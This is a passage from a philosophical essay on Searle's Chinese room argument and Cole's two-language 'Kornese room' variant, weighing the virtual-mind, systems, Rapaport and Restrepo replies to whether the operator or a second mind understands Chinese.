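Cole's example is a computer that contains an Intel 8088 chip, the processor of the original IBM PC, and that runs software to make it behave like a Zilog Z80, a processor in many home computers of the period. The 8088 and the virtual Z80 have different properties:

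| Property | Intel 8088 | Virtual Z80 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 8088 machine code | Z80 machine code, which the 8088 can't run without translation |
| Usual size of the numbers it works with | 8 or 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Memory it can address | 1,048,576 bytes | 65,536 bytes |
| Registers (small stores inside the processor) | One set | A main set and a spare set that it can swap in |
| Speed | Depends on the chip's clock | Slower, because each instruction takes several 8088 instructions |
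| Physical parts | A silicon chip with metal pins | None of its own |

Since identical things share all their properties, the virtual Z80 is not the 8088. The same chip could also run a second virtual machine with separate memory, such as a 6502, the processor of the Apple II. This would parallel the Kornese room, because neither virtual machine would have access to the other's data.

A virtual Z80 does real arithmetic. If it works out a company's payroll, nobody has to do the sums again on a physical Z80. But a simulation doesn't always produce the thing it simulates. Rapaport gives the example of an actor playing Hamlet, who doesn't really kill anyone when he "kills" Polonius but really does kiss someone when he "kisses" Ophelia.

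Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992), in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*, disagree about which of these a virtual mind would be like. The computer scientist Donald Perlis argues that if computation produces minds, it produces them at a virtual level. On this view, the operator's brain produces his mind, and by following the rules he does for a second mind what his neurons do for his own. The psychologist Stevan Harnad replies that a "virtual mind" is only a system of symbols that we can consistently interpret as if it had a mind. He says that if we ignore the difference between really having a property and merely being interpretable as having it, we might as well ignore the difference between real and simulated fires.

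Cole's comparison can't settle whether understanding is more like arithmetic or fire. The Z80 example shows only that the activity of one thing can produce another thing with different properties, which is enough for Cole's conditional conclusion.

Patrick Hayes, another computer scientist, doubts that the operator creates a virtual machine at all. The operator reads the rules, thinks about how tedious they are and can take a nap whenever he likes. In a computer, by contrast, the instructions cause the processor's behavior. Hayes compares the operator to a programmer who checks code for mistakes with pencil and paper. Perlis answers that people can interrupt a computer's programs too, and Ned Block replies that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism controlled by those rules. If Hayes is right, there is no virtual person in the room, but this doesn't help Searle.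 As Hayes points out, if the operator isn't running the program, we can't use his failure to understand Chinese to conclude anything about machines that are running it.

### Why Cole rejects the systems reply

Cole applies the same reasoning to the other candidates. If the room contains a computer instead of a man, we can let *O* be the computer and leave the rest of the proof as it is. One computer produces both conversations, and it can't be two people. If you ask in Korean whether it understands Chinese, the answer is no, but if you ask in Chinese, the answer is presumably yes. Cole concludes that attributing the understanding to the computer itself would be a mistake.

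The program is not the Chinese speaker either. According to Cole, a virtual person exists only through the computer's activity, whereas a program can sit on a shelf for years without anyone running it. Rapaport, borrowing from Tanenbaum, compares a process, which is a running program, to a live animal and the program itself to a dead one. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, raises a further objection to identifying thinkers with programs. Suppose two computers run the same intelligent program, Think 1.3, and the thinker on one is happy while the thinker on the other is not. If both thinkers were the program, Think 1.3 would be both happy and not happy.

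That leaves the whole system. If it is the Chinese speaker, it seems to be the Korean speaker for the same reason, and then there is only one speaker instead of two. Cole therefore disagrees with the systems reply. He thinks the running system creates the two speakers but is neither of them, and that minds and persons are in general more abstract than the physical systems that realise them.

A defender of the systems reply can answer that the room contains two systems. One consists of the operator and the Chinese rules and database, and the other consists of the operator and the Korean rules and database. They overlap, as two companies do when they share an accountant, but they aren't identical. If each speaker is a different system, no single thing has to be two speakers, and Cole's proof doesn't apply. This is a good reply to the example as Cole describes it, and it keeps most of the original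 systems reply.

It works less well when the speakers share more of their physical parts. Rapaport observes that even a room with only one program runs two processes, because each process has its own "state vector", a record of the next instruction and the current values of the variables. Suppose the operator uses one rulebook for both languages and keeps both records in the same notebook, with their entries mixed together on every page. The defender can still distinguish two systems, but only by how the operator uses the entries. The pattern of activity then determines which marks belong to which speaker, which brings the systems reply close to Cole's view. Cole also argues that a new operator could take over without changing who the Chinese speaker is, which would be a problem for anyone who counts the operator as part of her.

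Olson complains that the word "system" can refer to almost anything. If the Chinese speaker is a system, we should be able to say, at least roughly, which atoms belong to it. The operator's hand seems to be involved in producing the answers, but it's less clear whether his lungs are part of the Chinese speaker. Olson considers the rule that a thinker consists of only the parts directly involved in its thinking. But different parts may be involved in seeing a face and in remembering a name, in which case no single thinker could do both.

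Cole's view raises the question of what a virtual person would be. Olson argues that there can't be thought without something that thinks, so it isn't enough for Cole to say that the running computer "creates understanding". Olson prefers the view that the computer hardware would do the thinking, but he admits that this has awkward consequences. The hardware still exists after someone shuts down the program and erases its data, though we are tempted to say that a thinker has ceased to exist. And if someone transfers the data to another computer, the thinker can't go with them. Cole's virtual person could be closer to what we expect a person to be in both respects.

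But Olson finds worse problems with the alternatives. Some philosophers think that a statue and the clay it is made of are two things that consist of the same matter. If a virtual person were related to a computer in this way, two physically identical things would be in the same place, and only one of them would have a mind. In a computer version of the Kornese room there might be three, two of them with opposite opinions about China. A virtual person might instead be a bundle of events in the computer. Olson objects that the events would then do the thinking, which he compares to claiming that dances dance. Or a thinker might be the part of the computer's history during which the program is running. That might distinguish the speakers if the computer ran the Chinese program in the morning and the Korean one in the afternoon, but not if it ran both all day.

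Engineers don't have to answer such questions about the Z80. They can say that the virtual machine added the numbers or that the 8088 did, and the payroll is the same either way. But when a computer runs the Kornese room, there is at most one person in it if we say that the computer understands both Chinese and Korean, and two if we say that the virtual speakers understand them.

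## The view that the room contains only the operator's mind

Cole's proof shows that the Chinese speaker, if there is one, is not the operator. Searle could accept the whole proof, because he thinks there is no Chinese speaker. On his view, the Kornese room contains two sets of rules but only one mind, the operator's, however witty the Chinese answers are.

### Two subsystems in one man

Some people thought that the man in the internalised room contained two subsystems, one for each language. They admitted that he didn't know the Chinese stories were about hamburgers, but thought that he, as a symbol-manipulating system, still understood Chinese.

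Searle insisted that only the English subsystem knows what hamburgers are, and he also denied that the Chinese subsystem is separate from it. He argued that because the man follows rules written in English, the Chinese subsystem is just the part of the English one that does this meaningless symbol manipulation.

Searle is right that the work draws on the man's English, but what the work produces may be distinct from the work itself. Someone who knits a jumper from an English pattern uses some knowledge of English, but the jumper isn't part of that knowledge. As Block objected, Searle's comparison of the two subsystems describes only what the operator knows. If Searle offers it as a reason to think there is no second mind, he begs the question, which is the fault he finds in the systems reply.

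Searle's argument works better as a demand for evidence. He asks what grounds anyone has, apart from the program and its good answers, for believing in a subsystem that understands Chinese. Read this way, he claims that nobody has given him a reason to believe in a second mind, without assuming that there isn't one.

This complaint is fair to anyone who relies on the quality of the answers, but less fair to Chalmers, who starts from a living speaker and replaces her neurons one at a time. Searle did discuss a program that copies the brain. The man follows it by turning valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, until the answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that it is absurd to think the two together do. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the neurons' firing but not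 their power to produce understanding. He wrote years before Chalmers, however, and doesn't consider what would happen to the speaker's mind if someone gradually replaced her brain with pipes.

In the 1992 symposium by Hayes and colleagues, Perlis accuses Searle himself of begging the question. Perlis is defending computationalism, the theory that mental states are computational states, against what he sees as a failed disproof. The theory predicts a mind at a virtual level, above the operator's. Perlis complains that when Searle has to rule this mind out, he merely says that it isn't there. Harnad answers that Searle never had a proof and didn't need one. On Harnad's account, Searle showed that a seemingly plausible theory had an implausible consequence, and counted this against it.

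Harnad is right that this is a legitimate way to argue. But unless the story makes the second mind seem less likely than it did before, it will persuade only people who already rejected computationalism. The story adds a man who can tell us that he doesn't understand Chinese, so the argument depends heavily on how much weight his testimony deserves.

### The operator as a witness

Harnad edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* when it published Searle's article. The article did not impress him, and he meant to write a refutation. But he spent so long in online discussions rebutting what he considered bad objections to Searle that he ended up as one of the argument's few defenders. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) explains why he thinks the operator's testimony is so valuable.

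Normally nobody can look into another mind to check that it is there. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, points out that anyone who tries to explain the mind by building machines runs into this old problem. But computationalism allows one exception, because it holds that a program produces the same mental states whatever hardware runs it. If a computer understands Chinese just because it runs a certain program, you can run the program yourself and see whether you understand Chinese. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". When Searle imagines running the program, he finds only symbols he doesn't understand.

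The periscope works against the claim that whatever runs the program understands Chinese, but not against the weaker claim that something understands Chinese when the program runs. Both claims make the hardware irrelevant, but under the weaker one the question is about a mind other than the operator's, and he can report only on his own. He is like the man in Maudlin's toothache example, who reports that his own teeth feel fine when the question is about someone else's.

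Harnad dismisses this reply as ad hoc, adopted only to rescue a theory in trouble. He finds it hard to believe that memorising a great many meaningless symbols would create another conscious being in someone's head, and remarks that "even Creationism could be saved by ad hoc speculations of this order". In the symposium by Hayes and colleagues, he adds that the normal causes of multiple personality are things like childhood sexual abuse, not memorising rules.

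The charge of being ad hoc is partly fair. Searle's targets had said that the computer understands, and some of them started to talk about a second mind only after he took the computer's place. But engineers were already running one machine inside another, so Perlis didn't have to invent virtual levels to answer Searle's argument. The point about multiple personality is weaker. Nobody has memorised a program that could pass for a native speaker, and Hayes calls the idea "complete fantasy". People who learn their times tables don't acquire a second personality, but that is poor evidence about what would happen to someone who memorised such a program.

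Hayes would set aside the man's testimony. He thinks a man who consciously works through the rules isn't running the program. If the program were running in him, he would go into a kind of trance, and something else would take over his hearing and his jaw. As a test, Hayes proposes asking the man in English how it's going while you wait for an answer in Chinese. If he tells you to shut up because he is trying to keep track of the rules, the program isn't running. Hayes also wonders whether, if you asked in Chinese what was in the man's left trouser pocket, his hand would move down to find out without his knowing why.

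Harnad objects that Hayes believes in the second personality only once the man is no longer awake to contradict him. He asks us to imagine instead a man so practised that he can work through the rules while chatting in English, as people chat while they drive. It is hard to see why the program would be running when the man is not awake but not when he is chatting. Harnad has the stronger case here, since the definition of running a program should not depend on the state of mind of whatever is running it.

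Block's and Perlis's arguments don't require the operator to be in a trance. Perlis points out that a man in a coma couldn't follow the rules, so any mind that depended on his work would disappear too. Block and Perlis accept everything the operator says and deny only that he is in a position to know what the Chinese speaker understands. Harnad's joke about disqualifying a witness until he falls asleep therefore doesn't apply to their arguments.

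### Marco and Polo

J. Christopher Maloney defended the one-mind view differently in *The Right Stuff* (*Synthese*, 1987). He called the man who has memorised the rules Marco and the supposed Chinese speaker Polo. The two share one body and one set of senses. Marco learned the rules for Chinese symbols as he learned the rules of poker. When he wins at poker, we credit him and don't suppose that learning the game gave him a second mind that plays it for him. Maloney saw no more reason to credit Polo with the Chinese conversation.

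This argument doesn't depend on any description of what Polo knows, so it avoids the problem with Searle's comparison. Anyone who believes Polo exists has to find a difference between the two skills.

Cole first considers the body that Marco and Polo share. Two programs can share a computer by time-sharing, in which the processor alternates between them, or by parallel processing, in which both run at once. Cole says that implementing a person differs from both. Polo, if he exists, exists because Marco follows the rules, not because the two take turns or work side by side, so it is no surprise that Polo has no eyes of his own.

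Sharing senses isn't the same as sharing perceptions either. Searle imagines himself inside a robot, receiving some symbols that come from a television camera and handing out some that move the robot's arms and legs. He knows nothing about the camera or the limbs, and he doesn't see what is in front of the robot. Searle concludes that nobody sees it. But if a second mind did, it would depend on his work for everything it saw and still share none of his perceptions.

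Cole then changes the poker example to make it more like the Chinese room. The man has the rules in code and follows them blindly. Suppose he receives a slip marked 7714 and, following the rulebook, sends back 302. He has raised the stakes on a worthless hand without knowing it. Cole says such a man does not play poker as himself. The other players may think they are up against a reckless bluffer, while the man disapproves of gambling and does not know there are other players.

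This answers Maloney's question about Marco. An ordinary poker player knows what a flush is and wants to win, and Marco has no comparable grasp of the Chinese conversation. But Marco's lack of understanding doesn't show that Polo understands Chinese, because Polo may not exist.

Perlis and Harnad disagree about this in the case of chess. Perlis imagines a man who produces brilliant chess by following rules that mention only pixels and commands to motors. Perlis thinks that chess is plainly being played, though not by the man in any interesting sense. Harnad denies this because he thinks chess needs a player, and here there are only symbols that we can interpret as chess. Perlis is closer to the way people talk, since they say that they lost to a computer, but they don't believe that the computer wanted to win. If something can play a game without having a mind, then even a poker player distinct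 from Marco needn't be a second mind.

### Reading a mind into the answers

Harnad (1990), in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, argues that so many people find a mind in the symbols because they put it there themselves. He compares them to someone who reads a meaning into tea leaves and, when challenged, defends it by reading more out of the same leaves. In the room's case, we translate some symbols as a statement about breakfast and then cite that statement as evidence that somebody remembers breakfast.

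As a remedy, Harnad recommends putting the symbols into a code we can't read and restoring their meaning only to the extent that a robot's interactions with the world connect them to the things they stand for. But the code would also hide evidence of real minds. If a Chinese woman wrote to you in a cipher you couldn't break, you would see no sign that she understood anything, even though she understood her letters perfectly well. The room also differs from tea leaves, which can be read in almost any way, because its next answer can show that your interpretation is wrong. Harnad accepts that the symbols, unlike a stone, would support a consistent interpretation. He denies only that this would amount to having a mind.

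Searle also argues that the systems reply implies that minds are everywhere. At some level of description, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs. If input, output and a program are enough for understanding, he sees no principled way to deny that stomachs, hearts and livers understand. He rejects the objection that a stomach takes in food rather than information, because the Chinese marks aren't information to the operator either, and programmers could treat food as information if they wanted to.

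A functionalist will answer that the stomach doesn't run the right program. To treat digestion as a conversation in Chinese, the programmers would need an interpretation that also gave sensible answers to questions nobody had yet asked, and there is no reason to think digestion allows one. Harnad's remark about stones counts against Searle here.

Searle's complaint has more force against McCarthy, who wrote in 1979 that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Someone who accepts that will easily accept a second mind in the room. Searle replies that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He asks his readers to think for one minute about real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. This rules out the thermostat, but it works less well against the witty woman of seventy-two, whose letters could be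 dogmatic about Mao and superstitious about the number four. The letters might still express nobody's beliefs, but showing that would take more than a minute's thought.

Harnad partly agrees with Searle, but he thinks the argument defeats only the claim that minds are nothing but computation. If understanding also depends on the physical workings of a robot's senses, the operator is no longer the entire system, because he can take over the robot's symbol manipulation but can't be its camera. Harnad thinks the periscope fails in that case. He therefore allows that a suitable robot might have a mind, though he would still say that the operator's is the only mind in a room that does nothing but exchange letters. Searle thinks that adding the camera only gives the operator more symbols.

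### Penrose and the physics of the brain

In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose describes the minds we know of as features of the activity of brains, which obey the same physical laws as everything else. He asks whether those laws and conscious thinking are computable, and answers that consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer could reproduce. If so, no rulebook can create a second mind, because an operator with a rulebook can only compute. This is a better argument than his argument from an India-sized room, which depends on our finding disembodied understanding hard to believe.

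Penrose's argument is also awkward for Searle to use, because Searle grants his opponents a rulebook that gives answers as good as a native speaker's. If understanding involves something that no computer can reproduce, there may be no such rulebook, and then we can't learn anything from imagining a man who follows it. Penrose's view also rests on an unconfirmed conjecture about physics.

Aaron Sloman's review of Penrose, *The emperor's real mind* (1992), distinguishes eight versions of strong AI. It concludes that the excessively strong versions, which Penrose and Searle attack, are not worth defending or attacking, while weaker ones remain problematic. Someone who believes in the second mind therefore needn't claim that anything with the right program has a mind, and can add requirements about how the program controls what the system does.

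### The burden of proof

Cole admits that he can't prove there is a second mind. He appeals to inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe. If you come home to find the washing-up done and a coat in the hall, you conclude that somebody is in, though you haven't seen anyone. The Chinese answers are apt and funny, and they remain consistent for years. Cole thinks the best explanation for them is a person who understands Chinese, and the operator is not that person. We use the same inference when we credit other people with minds.

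Searle dismisses the comparison to other people. He says the problem is what he attributes to others when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. It can't be just computation with the right output, since he thinks the room has that without any understanding. This reply won't persuade Cole, because he disputes that there is no understanding in the room.

Searle has a better answer in his discussion of robots. He agrees that if a robot behaved just like us and we knew nothing more about it, we would find it rational, even irresistible, to credit it with a mind. But if we then discovered a man inside, matching symbols according to rules, we would have another explanation of the robot's behaviour, and the hypothesis that it has a mind would become "unwarranted and unnecessary". By contrast, we can't make sense of what a dog does without supposing that it wants and notices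 things, and we can see that its eyes and nose are made of much the same stuff as ours.

A defender of Searle can therefore argue, against Cole, that the answers are good because the programmers understood Chinese and wrote good rules. This is clearly right about Block's Aunt Bubbles machine, whose programmers wrote every reply in advance. It is less convincing for a program that can discuss things its programmers never thought of. A teacher's knowledge of French explains why her pupils speak it well, but the pupils still understand what they are saying.

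The defender might say instead that the program explains the answers by itself, whoever wrote it. But a complete account of a Chinese woman's neurons would explain everything she says, and it wouldn't follow that she has no mind. Searle needs a reason why an explanation in terms of rules excludes a mind when one in terms of neurons doesn't.

Searle's reason is that brains have the power to cause understanding, as other organs have the power to make milk, and nobody expects milk from a computer simulation of lactation. Each of us also knows that one brain, our own, goes with a mind, and the Chinese woman's brain is very like it. We have no comparable evidence about a rulebook. This difference justifies more confidence that she has a mind than that the room does, but it doesn't justify certainty that the room has none. Searle allows that Martians might have minds although their brains are made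 of different stuff, and he calls this an empirical question.

Harnad observes that nobody can prove that a stone doesn't understand Chinese, so the bare possibility of a second mind is no reason to believe in one. Searle's defenders can make the weaker claim that the operator's mind is the only one in the room we have good reason to believe in. Harnad takes roughly this position when he says that Searle's argument isn't a proof but makes "the only plausible prediction based on what we know". New evidence, or an argument like Chalmers's, could overturn this weaker claim. Searle wanted to show that no program could ever be enough for a mind, which would require ruling out a second mind altogether.

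## The view that the operator himself understands Chinese

Searle, Block and Cole disagree about whether there is a second mind in the room, but they all accept that the operator does not understand Chinese. A few writers deny this. They think Searle's argument fails at its third step, because the operator does come to understand Chinese by running the program, even if he says he doesn't. If they are right, a reply to Searle does not need to posit a second mind.

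Rapaport defended a version of this view in his comments on Cole's paper in New Orleans in April 1990. He agrees that the Chinese speaker is not the Korean speaker. But he thinks the important relation between the operator and the two speakers is implementation, and one thing can implement two others, just as one sheet of paper can carry two drawings. Cole's proof that the operator is neither speaker therefore does not settle whether the operator understands what they understand. Cole had also argued that a new operator could take over without interrupting the Chinese speaker's conversation. Rapaport accepts this too, since different machines can implement the same thing.

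### Program, process and machine

Rapaport distinguishes a program and the process of running it from the machine that carries out the instructions, which could be a chip or a man with a pencil. In a kitchen, the program would be the recipe, the machine would be the cook, and the process would be the cooking, which at any given moment has reached a particular step, such as adding the stock.

Rapaport thinks that a program can't understand anything by itself, just as a recipe can't make soup by itself. In his written comments he says that the process understands Chinese. But in a letter he sent to Cole with the draft, he had already changed his mind and thought that understanding is a process and the machine running the program does the understanding. This seems better, because we say that the cook makes the soup, not that the cooking does. It also makes the operator a candidate again, because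 he is a machine that runs the program.

The operator is not the only candidate for understanding Chinese, since one machine can run on another. Rapaport argues that whatever the top machine does, the machines beneath it do as well. Suppose a program written in Lisp finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly, and other software translates the program into another language, C. You could use the C version to find greatest common divisors without knowing that a Lisp version had existed. So a machine running the C version also computes greatest common divisors, and so does one running the machine code below it.

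Rapaport makes the same point about universal Turing machines, which can do the work of any other computing machine when given a description of it. If you give one a description of a machine that finds greatest common divisors, along with two numbers, it will return their greatest common divisor. It might imitate the other machine step by step, or determine that machine's purpose and use a different method. He says it computes greatest common divisors either way.

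He concludes that if the virtual person understands Chinese, so does every machine beneath it, including the operator. He still gives the top level a special role, because we can best explain what is going on at that level. Someone who had only the machine code might never work out what it was for.

The step from computing to understanding needs more support. A machine computes greatest common divisors if it reliably gets the right answers by a suitable method, so the lower machines count as computing them too. But some properties of a virtual machine don't belong to the machine beneath it. Cole's virtual Z80, for instance, can address much less memory than the 8088 that runs it. Rapaport needs a reason to think that understanding, like computing, also belongs to the lower machine.

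### A student who doesn't know what she is computing

Cole does not accept that the computer in the Kornese room understands Chinese, partly because it answers in Korean that it knows no Chinese. Rapaport replies that the computer might understand Chinese without understanding that it does.

He compares it to a student in an introductory computing course. Her teacher gives her a complicated set of Turing machine instructions that cover only how to move along a tape and when to write or erase a mark. Nobody tells her that the instructions compute a greatest common divisor, and she doesn't know what that is.

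Suppose the tape has one row of 48 strokes and another of 18. The instructions amount to erasing as many strokes from the longer row as there are in the shorter one, and repeating this until the rows are equal. The rows change like this:

(48, 18) → (30, 18) → (12, 18) → (12, 6) → (6, 6)

She reports six strokes, and 6 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. Rapaport says she is surely computing greatest common divisors, although she doesn't understand that she is.

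He is right about that, but the student, who is supposed to be like the operator, doesn't understand greatest common divisors. By analogy, the operator produces Chinese without understanding it, as Searle said.

Rapaport's other example is closer to what he needs. A Korean scholar writes eloquently about some plays without knowing that they are translations of Shakespeare, so he understands Shakespeare but doesn't know that he does. However, the scholar lacks only the fact that Shakespeare wrote the plays. He could explain in Korean why Hamlet puts off his revenge, whereas the operator can't explain what any of the notes was about in any language he knows.

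Rapaport adds that if the student later learned about greatest common divisors, she should eventually recognise that she had been computing them all along. If the operator later learned Chinese and could read the slips, he would say that he had been writing Chinese all along, but he would hardly say that he had been understanding it.

### Adding with a calculator

Rapaport's second main example begins with puppets. He thinks that if he makes a glove puppet write a numeral on a blackboard, he has written the numeral, though indirectly. He thinks the same about a marionette, a little less confidently. If he presses buttons that make a robot write the numeral, he has also written it, in a roundabout way.

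Rapaport finds the pocket calculator the clearest case. Suppose you key in 47 + 38 and the display shows 85. You have added two numbers, though perhaps by a different method from the one you use in your head. You can also do the sum in your head at the same time to check the result. Rapaport says that the operator similarly has two unrelated ways of understanding language, one for English and one for Chinese. When the operator runs both the Chinese and the Korean speaker, he is like someone using two calculators.

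People who had never learned arithmetic could add in this way if someone told them which buttons to press. They could truthfully say they didn't know how to add, but they would still be adding. Rapaport makes the same point about standard deviations, which a person can compute on a calculator without knowing what they are.

But he then wonders whether the calculator does the adding, while the person merely supplies the energy. He imagines replacing the operator's cards with a calculator for Chinese, so that the English rules tell the operator which buttons to press. In that case, he says, it is the calculator and its program that understand, and the operator sets them going. Perhaps the operator himself doesn't understand Chinese "except indirectly and ignorantly".

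This concedes a lot to Searle, who denied that the operator understands Chinese in the way he understands English. Searle could accept that the operator understands it indirectly and ignorantly, if that only means that he operates something that produces Chinese. If there is real understanding in the room, as Rapaport believes, it seems to come from the process the operator runs. Rapaport says he doesn't object to calling this process a virtual person, so his view is close to Cole's.

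In his letter to Cole, Rapaport also says that the operator understands Chinese only while he is running the program. This is an odd way to understand a language, since a Chinese speaker still understands Chinese when she is asleep or talking to someone in English.

### Restful and disturbing music

In the published version of his paper, Cole grants that someone might understand Chinese without knowing it. But he says one person can't find Chinese music both always restful and always disturbing. The two speakers in the Kornese room could easily differ in this way.

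Rapaport's view seems to depend on a general principle, which we can write with *O* for the operator, *V* for a virtual person and *M* for a mental state:

If *O* implements *V*, and *V* has *M*, then *O* has *M*.

If *M* is understanding Chinese or understanding Korean, the principle implies that the operator understands both languages, which is possible. But if *M* is an attitude to Chinese music, the principle implies that he always finds the music restful, as the Chinese speaker does, and always finds it disturbing, as the Korean speaker does. Nobody can do both, so the principle can't hold for every mental state.

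Rapaport could say that the operator finds the music restful through one program and disturbing through the other. We sometimes qualify what people do in this way. A councillor might support a new road as chair of the transport committee and oppose it as a resident. But a Chinese song that comes on the radio while the operator is working either calms him or doesn't. Saying that he finds it restful "through the Chinese program" seems to be a roundabout way of saying that the Chinese speaker finds it restful.

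A better option is to grant the operator the understanding but not the attitudes. Understanding a language is at least partly an ability, and abilities don't usually conflict. Someone who can swim can also learn to ski. Attitudes can conflict, since nobody can be both calmed and disturbed by the same music every time they hear it. This would also explain why the operator needn't share the Korean speaker's ignorance of Chinese, because the machine that runs both speakers can have an ability that one of them lacks.

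But Rapaport argued that the lower machines do whatever the top one does. If a program can produce understanding, it can presumably produce a taste in music as well. To make an exception for attitudes, he needs a reason besides avoiding a contradiction, and he gave none.

It is also hard to separate understanding from attitudes in a single speaker. If you ask the Chinese speaker whether she would like to go to a concert, she understands the question partly because she remembers other concerts and knows what she enjoys. The operator has none of these memories or preferences. Without them, his supposed understanding seems to be only the ability to produce the right slips.

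Even if Rapaport can separate the two, Cole keeps most of what he wanted. If the room contains someone who really finds Chinese music restful, and the operator doesn't, that someone is not the operator.

Cole's earlier view is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which he wrote, cites his *Thought and thought experiments* (1984) for the view that a man who memorised the rules would be like a case of multiple personality, with two persons in one head. But Cole described the 1984 article differently in 1991, so the 1991 paper is a safer source for the two-person view.

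The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that if the conscious neurons in Cole's 1984 article thought only in Chinese, they could still together produce someone who understood English and no Chinese. Rapaport can accept this, because no single neuron runs the whole program. But if one Chinese-speaking demon did the work of all the neurons, as in Chalmers's series, Rapaport would have to say that the demon understood English.

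### Restrepo's persons reply

In *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 1* (2012), the philosopher Ricardo Restrepo argues that whether strong AI is true depends on what the operator understands. Here he sides with Searle against Copeland's logical reply. In a second paper he argues, against Searle, that the operator does understand Chinese. He calls the two claims together the "persons reply", and he doesn't treat the operator's understanding as indirect.

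Restrepo points out that the first computers were people. Before electronic machines took over, businesses, governments and research establishments employed thousands of people as "computers" to calculate by rote. Turing modelled his machines on them. He described a human computer who follows fixed rules from a book and has an unlimited supply of paper, and who closely resembles Searle's operator. Restrepo imagines a manager who refuses to pay such a worker because the system of worker, pencils and paper did the accounts, not the worker.

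The manager is wrong, and the operator is a computer in this sense. But human computers were paid to calculate, whether or not they knew what the calculations were for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing wrote programs during the Second World War for human computers who didn't need to know what the programs were doing. This history also supports Searle's claim that a person can run a program without understanding what it is about.

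Restrepo's main analogy is a murder trial. A man has shot the milkman's son. His lawyer tells the jury that the system of man and gun did the killing, and that this implies nothing about his client, who is sitting in front of them without a gun. No jury would accept this. Restrepo thinks it is just as bad to say that the system of operator, rulebook and paper understands Chinese while the operator's own understanding is irrelevant.

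The analogy shows that using a tool doesn't usually turn one agent into another. But the man is a murderer partly because he knew what the gun would do and meant to kill. A postman who delivers a parcel without knowing that it contains a bomb isn't a murderer, even though he carried it to the door. The operator is more like the postman, because he doesn't know what his notes say. We wouldn't blame the system of postman and parcel either. We would look for whoever planned the killing. If we look in the same way for whoever meant what the notes say, we may find only the programmers, or we may find the Chinese speaker, and we can't tell which from who did the physical work.

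Restrepo makes a similar point about Block's example of a company that sells uranium though none of its employees does. He says a company with one member is a better comparison, because only one person works in the room, and if such a company sold uranium, that person sold it. This is true, but the person might have sold it without knowing it was uranium, believing it to be gravel.

### A hat, a notebook and a calculator

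Restrepo also compares the papers in the room to parts of a mind outside the skull. He imagines moving the language areas of a man's brain into a hat a metre high, with all their connections still working. The man himself would still understand English, and we wouldn't say that a larger system of man and hat understood it instead. Restrepo then discusses Otto, a character invented by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to remember. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks there.

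In both cases the man can use what is stored outside his head. The man in the hat can ask for directions and understand the reply, and Otto gets to the museum. The operator might have a slip in one of his baskets that gives the museum's address in Chinese, but he could work with it every day without learning where the museum was.

Restrepo then poses a dilemma about Block's comparison with multiple personality. If both personalities belong to one person, the operator understands Chinese through one of them. If they are two people, the second must have taken control and started to follow the rulebook, so the operator is no longer running the program. The second half misses Block's point, because in Block's story only the English speaker follows the rulebook, and the Chinese speaker exists because he does. The first half is more serious, because it isn't obvious that two personalities always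 make two people.

Restrepo admits that one example is "troubling" for him. A fourth-grader gets full marks on a multiplication test by secretly using a calculator, and surely some children who did this wouldn't understand multiplication. He suggests we could say the child does understand it while she has the calculator, and that the teacher wants to test something longer-lasting. But if the teacher asked her why 6 × 7 equals 7 × 6, the calculator wouldn't help her explain. Rapaport only has to say that she is multiplying, which is much more plausible.

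### Testing the operator

Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 2*, tries to show that the operator understands Chinese by treating him as a participant in psychological experiments. He credits an early version of this idea to a 1980 commentary on Searle by Robert Abelson, who worked with Schank at Yale. Restrepo swaps the languages to help English-speaking readers judge the results. His operator is a Chinese man who knows no English and runs a program for answering in English.

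If someone suggests going sailing at the bank, this man's answer might mention cold water but not security guards. In another test, he receives a story in which Roger has left his girlfriend for Gail, and the girlfriend wants him back. Roger comes home late from a party, and Gail asks, "Was she there?" When the experimenters ask who "she" is, the man answers that it is the ex-girlfriend. His reaction times would also match those of English speakers, who recognise BIRD as a word faster after seeing ROBIN than after seeing XXXX. Restrepo thinks the best explanation is that the man understands English, which is the explanation we give for other people.

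As Restrepo acknowledges, we know the results in advance, because Searle stipulated that the answers would be as good as a native speaker's. The tests also can't show who understands, because someone who believes in a second mind would expect the same answers. Asking the man in Chinese who "she" is would be more informative. If he is like Searle's operator, he won't even know that there was a story about a party.

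Restrepo thinks the operator would pass tests in both languages, but he reaches this conclusion by changing the rulebook. Searle's rules identify the symbols only by their shapes and don't give their meanings. Restrepo supposes that the original room's rulebook contains commands like "If asked to name a pencil in Chinese, output 笔." An operator who reads that command has learned a word of Chinese, just as he might from a dictionary.

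The operator in Restrepo's room would probably learn a good deal of Chinese, but that doesn't show that running a program is enough for understanding. Restrepo similarly says in his first paper that even if the operator understands, it doesn't follow that the symbol manipulation is sufficient, because the operator already has a mind of his own. This is hard to reconcile with the second paper's claim that the room confirms the computational theory of mind.

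Restrepo is more persuasive when he questions our confidence that the operator wouldn't understand. Chinese symbols look meaningless to people who can't read Chinese, but those people aren't running the program. To run it at the speed of a brain, the operator might need to perform 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. If each one required him to move a centimetre, he would travel 10<sup>11</sup> kilometres every second, more than 300,000 times as fast as light. Nobody knows what such a man would notice about his work, but that is no reason to think he would understand Chinese. A slower man using Searle's rulebook would still have only the shapes of the symbols to work from.

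## Whether the room's character can change without a change in the symbol manipulator

If the Chinese speaker and the operator are different people, you might expect each of them to be able to change without the other. The operator can fall in love or lose his faith without affecting the Chinese letters. The Chinese speaker seems less independent. Her opinion of Mao can't soften unless something changes in whatever manipulates the symbols, so a sceptic could conclude that she has no character of her own.

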